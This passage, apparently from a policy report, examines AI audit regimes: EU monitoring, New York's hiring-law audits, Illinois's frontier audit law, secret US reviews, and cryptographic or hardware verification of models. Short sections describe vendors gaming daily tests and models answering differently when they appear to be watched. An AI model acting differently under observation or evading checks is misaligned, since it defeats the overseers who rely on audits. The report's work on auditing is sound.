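The EU also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies with the law. Employers and other deployers may supply some of the data, but the providers' duty does not cover sensitive operational data from police forces.

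This is the broadest legal basis for continuous checking so far, but it falls short of continuous third-party auditing because the vendor would monitor itself under a plan it wrote. The article requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risks but sets no frequency, sample size or alarm threshold.

A template for monitoring plans could fill some of these gaps. The original law required the Commission to issue a binding template by 2 February 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* shows. The amended article calls for guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. That deadline is three months before the main rules for hiring systems take effect, which leaves vendors little time to set up monitoring. If the guidance included worked examples with thresholds, authorities could at least ask a vendor why its plan was weaker.

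Under AIUC-1, AIUC's certification scheme for AI agents, auditors review a company's operational controls once a year and repeat the technical tests at least once a quarter, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for a service that helps companies with the scheme.

The services that Chauvin and colleagues watched changed about 0.86 times a year on average. If changes came at random at that rate, a model would have about a 58 per cent chance of changing at least once during a year, the period for which New York accepts an audit, but about a 19 per cent chance during a quarter. Quarterly retesting would still leave a fault undetected for six weeks on average. Adding the hourly check of the rented model would cost almost nothing and could bring the next retest forward.

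### Privacy, cost and gaming

Samples of real use are the most realistic evidence but also the most intrusive. The auditor of the screening service would read the CVs of people who never agreed to share them with an auditor. Removing names helps, but the auditor still needs the applicants' ages to measure an age gap.

It would be better for the auditor's software to run on the vendor's computers and send out only totals, with people reading individual CVs only after an alarm. Brundage and colleagues mention one-way connections that let a small, agreed amount of information leave a data centre and allow nothing back in. Small samples also protect privacy, but they delay detection. With 50 real applications a week, a rise in wrongful rejections from 1 to 2 per cent would take about 15 weeks to detect.

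Experts also disagree about how much such samples can reveal. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors must sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, objects that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, but about different risks. Samples suit the screening service because its faults recur in thousands of ordinary decisions, but they would reveal little about whether a model might help design a weapon if nobody has yet asked it to.

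Computing is cheap compared with human review. At the prices Li gives, a strong grading model costs about $0.0016 per item, so grading two million short texts would cost about $3,100. Li's monitor grades every item with a weaker model and a sample with the stronger one, which cuts the cost to 64 per cent of that, or to 21 per cent in a version that misses more. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 50 applications a week needs more than eight hours, and a fuller audit costs more again. A small vendor could probably afford the automatic tests, but not the staff time to review many false alarms.

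Any test that runs every day gives the vendor many chances to learn it. The vendor could then make the service recognise the test CVs and treat them specially, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests. The auditor can make this harder by writing new CVs, sending them through accounts that look like those of ordinary employers, and varying when they are sent. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive markers in the questions so that auditors can check whether a model has learned them.

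A model can behave differently depending on who seems to be asking, even if nobody intends to cheat. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying whom they appeared to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI company. An auditor who logged in under a recognisable name might therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

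New questions make the tests harder to game, but they also make results harder to compare from month to month. The auditor could therefore keep a small secret set unchanged, use it rarely, and use new CVs for the daily tests.

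## Publishing audit results by law

Suppose the daily tests of the CV-screening service set off an alarm, and a fuller audit confirms that the service marks down older applicants. The vendor and the auditor know about the fault, but the employers who use the service and the applicants it rejected do not. A vendor would gladly advertise a good result without being required to, so a legal duty to publish mainly serves to make bad results public.

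### What a company could publish

In the age test described earlier, the service first failed with a gap of 4.3 percentage points, against a limit of 2, and passed with 0.6 after a repair. A law could require the vendor to publish this in several forms:

| Form | Content for the screening service | What it can hide or expose |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | all test results, logs, the vendor's instructions and its reply | exposes trade secrets; few people will read it |
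| Summary | both gaps, the limit, the versions tested, what the auditor left out | whoever writes it can play down the bad parts |
| Grade | B, on a scale from A to E | hides which fault lowered the grade |
| Pass or fail | passed | hides the first failure; gaps of 0.1 and 1.9 points look the same |
| Unresolved findings | two employers still use the faulty version | can help an attacker if the fault is a security flaw |

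The best form depends on the reader. A national authority may need the full report on the day the vendor receives it, so it can order a repair. An employer choosing between services needs the summary before signing a contract. An applicant needs a sentence in the job advertisement that names the service, with a link to the result.

Publishing an age gap does no extra harm, so the vendor has no good reason to delay. But publishing a flaw that lets criminals get around a model's safeguards could help them use it. Security researchers who find a hole in a program commonly give its maker a set period, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. The deadline discourages delay. The same rule could work for AI audits, although some flaws in AI models have no known fix.

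### Why good companies might publish anyway

Some economists would expect companies to publish most of this information without a law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose that buyers cannot see how good a service is, but each company can prove its quality at no cost. If every company stays silent, buyers pay the same price for every service, based on average quality. The best companies lose money this way, so they publish. The average quality of the silent companies then falls, which gives the next-best ones a reason to publish, and so on. Eventually only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers take silence as a sign of bad quality.

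The result changes if publishing costs something. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect, and publishing costs $10 per sale. If every company is silent, buyers expect a quality of 50 and pay $50. A company above 60 will publish, because it will earn more than $50 after the cost. Once those companies have published, the silent ones range from 0 to 60 and average 30, so every company above 40 publishes too. The cut-off then falls to 30, 25, 22.5 and so on, approaching 20.

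The cut-off for publishing falls no lower than 20. A company of quality 20 would earn $10 by publishing, after subtracting the $10 cost, and the same by staying silent, because the silent companies average 10. In general, if the cost is *c* and the cut-off is *q*, then *q* − *c* = *q* ÷ 2, so *q* = 2*c*. A cost of $30 would keep every company below 60 silent, and at $50 or more no company would publish.

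With a cost of $10, a fifth of the companies publish nothing. Buyers pay $10 for these companies' services, which is what the services are worth on average. But buyers can't distinguish a service of quality 2 from one of quality 18, and these are the companies that most need watching.

### Where the argument fails

The calculation assumes that outsiders know every company has a result to publish. Suppose instead that half of the companies, good and bad alike, have never had an audit, and that nobody can tell which. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or no result. Even if publishing costs nothing, audited companies below about 41 will stay silent, because buyers expect an average quality of about 41 from silent companies.

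Many buyers also fail to draw the right conclusion when a service doesn't publish its results. If half of them assumed that such a service was of average quality, and the price settled halfway between what the two groups would pay, the cut-off in the example with a $10 cost would rise from 20 to about 47.

Publishing also costs some vendors more than others. A vendor with a gap of 0.6 points pays for a web page, while one with a gap of 4.3 points may give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The companies with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to hide them, and a legal duty to publish doesn't change this if the fine is small or unlikely.

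Finally, the buyer may not be the person harmed. Employers buy the screening service, and some may care more about its speed than about older applicants. A vendor gains little by proving to such employers that its service is fair. The argument works better for qualities that buyers want for themselves, such as accuracy.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, comes closest to a trial of mandatory publication of AI audit results. It applies to software that strongly influences hiring or promotion in the city. Every year an independent auditor must compare how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, and the employer must post a summary on its website. Employers must also tell candidates that they use such software.

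The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool. The audits also don't have to cover age, so they would miss the fault in the screening service.

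For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, there were still only 14 reports and 12 notices.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers an employer only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override people's conclusions. If two employers used the same screening service and only one gave its ranking more weight than any other factor, only that one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The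 paper calls the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or has nothing to publish. The same uncertainty keeps companies below 41 silent in the example above.

There is some direct evidence that employers hid bad results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, while people in the auditing business thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level for some group.

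For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection, with every report they could find up to November 2024. It contains 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so this does not contradict the earlier count. But plenty of employers published at least one unfavourable number, so selective publication, though likely, is far from total.

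The law's fines may be too small to make an employer publish a bad audit result. The maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If an employer thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of paying the full $547,500 if it stays silent, its expected fine is about $27,000. If publishing would add 10 percentage points to its chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit, the expected cost of obeying the law is $200,000.

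### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the reports because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Few reports identified the version of the tool, so when a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, readers could not tell whether the tool or only the applicants had changed.

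In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, who could change the ratio considerably. Suppose that in the example with 100 men and 100 women, another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, or 27 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70 per cent could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

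Some audits may not have measured the tool. The law allows invented test data when there is too little real data, and one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit would probably find no bias in any tool, because random scores do not systematically favour any group.

The city did little to correct these faults. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32. When the staff made test calls to the city's telephone line about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the agency, a serious failure because enforcement depended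 largely on complaints. DLA Piper also reports that the agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Nobody knows whether the law reduced discrimination, because there is no record of how many tools employers used before it or how biased those tools were. The law changed at least one employer's behaviour. *Null Compliance* reports that the company said it used such tools elsewhere but had avoided using them for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether its human recruiters were any fairer than the tools.

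Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the authority, which would keep them in one public place in a standard format. Employers would have to register an audit before using a tool. This would help, but an employer could still decide that its tool was not covered. A law could close that gap by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses hiring software and to state the grounds for any exemption it claims. Failing to file a declaration would then be a violation in itself, and an inspector could check a random sample of the declarations.

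### Platform audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act applies the same idea to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act is not specific to AI, but the recommendation systems that determine what people see on these platforms rely heavily on it. The law firm Cooley sees the Act and the new Illinois law as part of the same trend towards outside audits.

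Each company pays for a yearly independent audit of whether it meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing and limiting the risks its service poses. It must publish the auditor's report within three months of receiving it, along with its response to the recommendations. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report and the reasons for each removal. This is a good model for AI audits because regulators can check whether the removals were justified. The possible fines, up to 6 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, also make failing to publish much riskier than it is in New York.

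The first reports came out in late 2024. Under the rules, the overall opinion is negative if the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on even one duty, so a platform that meets 49 of 50 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that meets 20. Readers have to go through a long document to find the difference.

The more detailed conclusions are also hard to compare between platforms. The Act requires measures against risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" but sets no numerical threshold. One auditor might accept a written policy and some evidence that staff follow it, while another might want proof that harmful posts became less common. A law that requires AI companies to publish audits would have the same problem unless it also specified the tests, or at least required auditors to state what would have counted as a failure.

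### The Hiroshima reports

Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, organisations that develop advanced AI answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, with no auditor involved. Twenty organisations, ranging from the largest American developers to much smaller bodies, took part in the first cycle in spring 2025.

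The organisations answered common questions mostly in their own words, so their answers were not comparable. Two developers might both write that they test whether their models can help with biological weapons. One may have paid specialists to work on the problem for three months, while the other may have run 50 automated questions in an afternoon. A reader could tell them apart only if both had volunteered the number of questions, the results and the version tested. The answers also describe an organisation's general practices more than any particular model, so they are a poor guide for choosing between two products.

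The questionnaire is still useful as an easy first step. It gives regulators a public statement to hold a company to and shows small developers how larger ones work. But a developer with poor practices can decline to answer it.

### Illinois's audit law

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require these audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The governor signed it in July 2026.

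The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only from "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement could therefore apply to the company that rents out the language model in the hiring example, but not to the vendor.

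From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the company has "substantially complied" with its main duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example through a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The auditor's report must describe any important departures from the rules, the company's internal controls, the methods and evidence used, and any conflicts of interest.

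The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report. It may black out whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the complete report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward.

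This is a large improvement on New York City's law. The public gets the report rather than only a table of ratios, there is little doubt about which companies must publish, and companies must explain their redactions. But the state receives only the redacted version. The Act exempts complete reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators may have expected the state to obtain some, but it gives officials no clear right to demand them. The Attorney General could presumably get the complete report during a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a violation. The European rule, under which regulators see the complete report and companies explain their redactions, would fix this without giving competitors or attackers any more information.

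The 30 days also begin only when the company receives the report, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver it, so the report could describe models that the company has already replaced. The audit measures compliance with the company's own safety plan, and a company can comply more easily if its plan is undemanding. Readers can at least judge how demanding the plan is, because it is published.

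Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. The penalty for failing to arrange the audit or to publish a required document is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue, and for a company with revenues of $50 billion it is 0.002 per cent. A company with something serious to hide might accept the fine. But because the law covers so few companies, a missing report would stand out and strongly suggest that the company was hiding something, much as the economists' argument predicts.

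Law firms are already advising companies on how to limit the damage from a bad report. Cooley warns that audits may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial gives companies time to fix what the auditor finds, which is one of the law's aims. But the public would see only the result after the fixes, as if the vendor of the screening service had published the gap of 0.6 points but not the earlier gap of 4.3.

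### Confidential reviews by the US government

The federal government has taken nearly the opposite approach. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, the government must observe suitable confidentiality terms, and the order does not provide for publishing results.

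The rules of the process are also secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

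The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government has also declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

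Some of this secrecy can be defended. Publishing the test questions could show people how to attack computer systems, and a developer that can refuse to take part will share more if it trusts the government to keep the information confidential. The review also happens before release, when a company can still fix the problems testers find.

None of this explains why the framework itself must be secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked the president to publish it. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts for security, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also warned that if only the largest companies know the rules, smaller and open-source developers will be at a disadvantage. This objection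 is practical as well as democratic, because small developers can't prepare for a test without knowing its standard.

The government could publish more without helping an attacker. For each model, it could give the name and version, the dates of the review, whether the testers found a serious problem, and whether the developer fixed it before release. The UK's AI Security Institute has published much more detail about some of its tests, including an account of how Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Britain's example suggests that a government can publish unflattering findings and still get access to new models.

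### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Companies object that a full audit report would reveal their methods to competitors. Most of the screening service's commercial value may lie in the vendor's instructions to the model. Applicants need to know the size of the age gap, not those instructions, and that figure reveals almost nothing about how the service works. The conflict is sharper for frontier developers because the evidence itself may help competitors, as with the material Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment.

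The usual answer is tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts. For the screening service and the model inside it, the tiers might look like this:

| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | the full report and the reasons for every redaction | the day the company receives it |
| Employers using the service | the summary and all unresolved findings that affect them | at once for a fault that is harming applicants; otherwise within 30 days |
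| Applicants | a plain sentence about the result, with a link | in the job advertisement |
| Everyone | the summary, the raw counts and a list of redactions | within 30 days |
| Everyone | details of security flaws | after the repair or a fixed deadline; never for instructions that would help build a weapon |

Tiers work only if someone checks what goes in each one. A company that decides alone what counts as a trade secret will tend to include embarrassing findings. An authority with the full report can overrule the company if the authority has the staff to read the reports and no reason of its own to hide them. A government that wants its national champion to succeed might have such a reason, so the neutral referee suggested earlier for Anthropic's redactions should also be independent of the government. Tiers also do not help a country whose authorities the company does not trust with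 the full report.

### Softer reports and misplaced trust

An auditor who knows that journalists and lawyers will read a report may soften its wording or deliver the worst findings by phone. Auditors who depend on the client for future work have even more reason to do this. Publication could therefore make the written report less frank than a private one, and less useful to the company's own engineers.

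The best protection against softened findings is probably to prescribe by law what the report must contain. An auditor can describe a gap of 4.3 points as "some variation between age groups", but cannot hide its size if the report must include the raw counts, the limit and the result of every test. This works less well for judgements about a company's safety culture or the risk of a catastrophe, which depend on the auditor's choice of words. For these, the authority could interview the auditors privately each year and compare what they say with what they wrote.

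Readers may also trust a good result too much. Gerchick and colleagues note that early news coverage of Local Law 144 presented it as requiring companies to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law sets no standard that a tool could fail. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor gave a "pass" on various points even where the race or sex of most applicants was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it gave a "fail".

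Even in an honest audit, a pass does not prove that a service is unbiased. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 screening services are biased, and that an audit catches 60 per cent of those and never fails a fair one. All 800 fair services then pass, along with 80 biased ones. About 9 per cent of the services that pass are therefore biased, compared with 20 per cent of all services. A pass is useful to an employer because it means the risk of bias is less than half as high, but it is not a reason to stop checking for bias.

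A regulator could reduce this misunderstanding by banning advertisements that say only that a system "passed". The vendor would have to write something like "age gap of 0.6 points, limit 2, tested on 20 October with the model version of 14 September; disability not tested". Most applicants would not study such a line, but employers' lawyers and competing vendors would, and they are the most likely to notice when the version in use is no longer the one the auditor tested.

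## Checking claims across borders without revealing secrets

An authority in the employers' country can rely on a foreign audit of the CV-screening service only if the auditor tested the same model that now ranks applicants there. The authority could check this by obtaining the model and comparing it with the one audited, but the model company will not risk sending its parameters abroad. Privacy law may also stop the vendor from handing over real CVs, and the auditor has to keep the test CVs secret.

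The United States and China have the same problem with much more at stake. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary ways to check them: oversight by people, mathematical proof, and infrastructure, including the chips that models run on.

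*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of such claims. One is that certain chips only run finished models and do not train new ones. Another is that those chips serve a specific model that has passed certain tests. The screening service needs to make a claim of the second kind. It would say that a specific model, with specific instructions, gave certain scores to the auditor's CVs, and that the same model and instructions now score real applicants.

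| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the authority must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by people | the model and the tests, on a computer in a guarded room | a signed report | the inspectors and whoever supplied the computer |
| Mathematical proof | the model's fingerprint, the test questions and the answers | a file that anyone can check | the cryptography and the program that checks the file |
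| Infrastructure | the model and the tests, both encrypted, on a suitable chip | the results and a signed list of the software that ran | the chip maker and usually the cloud company |

All three also depend on the author of the test. If the test CVs are badly chosen, each method will confirm a worthless result.

### Fixing the model with a fingerprint

Each approach needs to give the model an identifier that the company cannot secretly reassign to another model. The usual tool is a *commitment*, a fingerprint that is both binding and hiding. Binding means the company cannot later find a second model that matches the fingerprint, and hiding means nobody can learn the model's parameters from it. The salted hash that protects confidential registry fields is a simple commitment.

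The company must publish the fingerprint before it sees the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a cryptographically certified test that its developer knew in advance and still do much worse on new data. The auditor therefore needs fresh questions each time.

An ordinary hash of a large model takes minutes, but a commitment that also works with zero-knowledge proofs takes longer. In trials reported in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would need 14 to 16 hours, which is tolerable because the company makes the commitment only once per version.

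Companies often serve a compressed copy of a model to save money, and compression changes the model's fingerprint. If a company compresses the model on a protected computer that records both fingerprints, outsiders can tell which original the copy came from. The company also needs a separate fingerprint for the instructions it gives the model, because the model's fingerprint doesn't cover them.

On its own, a fingerprint proves very little. The company could publish the fingerprint of a well-behaved model and serve a different one.

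### Inspectors in a secure room

Inspection needs the least new technology. It could go like this:

1. The company and the foreign auditor agree on the claim and on a guarded room that neither controls alone.
2. The supplier delivers several identical computers. The inspectors choose one at random for the test and take another apart to look for hidden changes.
3. The company loads the model onto the chosen computer, which has no outside connection. Both sides calculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.
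4. The auditor runs the test CVs.
5. Both sides check what leaves the room, perhaps a single page of counts, and then destroy the computer's storage.
6. Without warning, an inspector visits the data centre that serves real customers and checks the fingerprint there.

The first five steps establish that the model produced the results. The sixth shows that the same model was in use on the day of the visit, but the company could replace it the next morning. More frequent visits would shorten the time a substitute could go unnoticed, but they would cost more. At a rough guess, four specialists working for two weeks would cost $50,000 to $100,000. The model runs no slower than usual.

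The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a more permanent arrangement. The two sides would build a data centre that both have verified, where they could run computations without revealing the data. They would also install special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres.

Human inspectors can notice things that nobody thought to test, such as an engineer hesitating when asked about a second copy of the model. But they also remember what they see, and a government may suspect that a foreign inspector is a spy. Dividing the material among several inspectors, as described earlier, limits what each one learns. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, but both sides would have to trust that system.

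Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, has published an argument that computation can protect secrets better. One side runs agreed code on its private data, and the other learns the result and can confirm that the agreed code ran on the right data. The other two approaches are ways to do this.

### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof would let the model company convince a foreign authority that the fingerprinted model gave a particular CV a particular score, without revealing the parameters. The authority needs the fingerprint, the CV, the score and the proof file. It can check the file without visiting the company, even years later.

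It seems impossible to check a long calculation without repeating it, but there are shortcuts. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the company states that grid *A* multiplied by grid *B* gives grid *C*. The auditor picks a random list of numbers, *r*, and checks whether

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*.

If each grid has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, multiplying *A* by *B* directly takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million. A false *C* could pass by luck, but the chance is at most one in 2.1 billion if the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number of about that size, which means that counting restarts from zero at the prime, as a clock does at twelve. In this check, the auditor sees all the numbers. A zero-knowledge system applies related checks to numbers that the company has committed to but not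 revealed, and adds random values so that the proof reveals nothing about those numbers except that they pass the checks.

These proofs used to be far too slow. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an older system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the model took to process them. As recently as September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated the technique as still needing research and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered it as a product.

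Two systems described in November have brought the cost down sharply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved every step of a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. One processor core can check a proof in 19 to 56 seconds, and a false proof has roughly a one in 10<sup>31</sup> chance of passing. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the parameters. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model completely, so Sable suits open-weight models.

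Anthropic's system, FlashProve, does hide the parameters. Solberg reports that it works on a model with 400 billion parameters and that each proof takes up about 18.8 megabytes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 72 times the normal time for reading a prompt. By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the model's most likely next token after a text of 1,024 tokens. This would severely limit a chatbot, but it suits the screening service quite well because the instructions and a short CV could fit into 1,024 tokens and the score could be the next token.

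FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one chip, so the age test of 2,000 CVs would take about five hours. Proving all two million applications the service might handle in a year would take one chip about 213 days. At $3 an hour, this would cost about $15,000, and the proofs would fill 38 terabytes. The vendor could avoid most of this by proving only the cases that an authority picks at random afterwards.

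Some methods are faster but prove less. *FlashProve-Next* describes a method that checked 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter model in 21 minutes. This check would expose a company that had replaced the whole model, since every block would be different, but would usually miss a change to a single block. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system, but its proofs must include some of the model's parameters.

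A proof system also needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly from one computer to another. In FlashProve, the whole-number version's most likely next token differed from the original model's in 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. The proof applies only to the whole-number version. If the company has that version audited but serves customers the original, the authority has a valid proof about a model that customers do not use.

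A proof also cannot show that the score is fair, that the vendor's instructions are lawful or that recruiters read the CVs. Anthropic's team has machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol, but it has only tested the programs that implement the protocol. A mistake in those programs could allow a false statement to pass verification.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is much faster because the chip runs the model almost normally and adds a signed statement. A protected area of a chip, called a *secure enclave*, encrypts everything in its memory so that the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties can use one for a test:

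1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The maker publishes a certificate, so that anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. The auditor and the model company each send a random number. The chip signs the hashes together with that number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.
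4. Both parties compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. If the software's source is public, they can rebuild it and calculate the hashes themselves.
5. If everything matches, the company sends its encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted questions.
6. The enclave runs only code that both have approved, releases the results and shuts down.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, with confidential questions on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Brundage's institute, AVERI, used a set from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI tests, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote its own. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the trial for Google DeepMind in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the coordinating software, states in *PySyft used for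 first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators never saw the model's parameters and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or answers. The pilot was an advance on the earlier trial by Anthropic and the British institute, which used an old public model and five sample questions.

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5 per cent, citing an earlier figure from the chip maker Nvidia. They now see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle. They acknowledge three gaps in the pilot. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy of the operating system. Google's own service checked and signed the attestation.

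The last gap matters most for a foreign authority. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that checked the signatures. AVERI accepted this, but a government checking a rival's model probably would not.

Protecting a model's secrets slows an audit more when the auditor looks inside the model. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran a model with about 744 billion parameters on eight protected chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that protection slowed the model by 5 to 7 per cent in ordinary use and by 33 to 38 per cent when the auditor recorded its internal signals. Most of the extra delay came from the recording tool, which makes the processor and the graphics chips exchange many more encrypted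 messages. McCann-Sayles and Verma's employer sells the protected computing service used in the trial, but the figures are specific enough for others to check.

The trial also shows how quickly the hardware is improving. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described enclaves as better suited to single-chip tasks than to training a leading model. Two months later, Pour Demain's trial used eight chips, though training a leading model takes thousands.

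These trials cover only the first half of the claim, that a certain model produced certain results. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that also covers the second half, that customers are served the same model. After the test, the enclave publishes a signed record of the result and the fingerprints of the model and test in a public log. The company then serves customers from another enclave, which loads a model only if its fingerprint matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its result.

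The prototype ran a small model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip. The 2026 trials suggest that graphics chips with enclaves would remove most of that difference.

### How the screening service could use them

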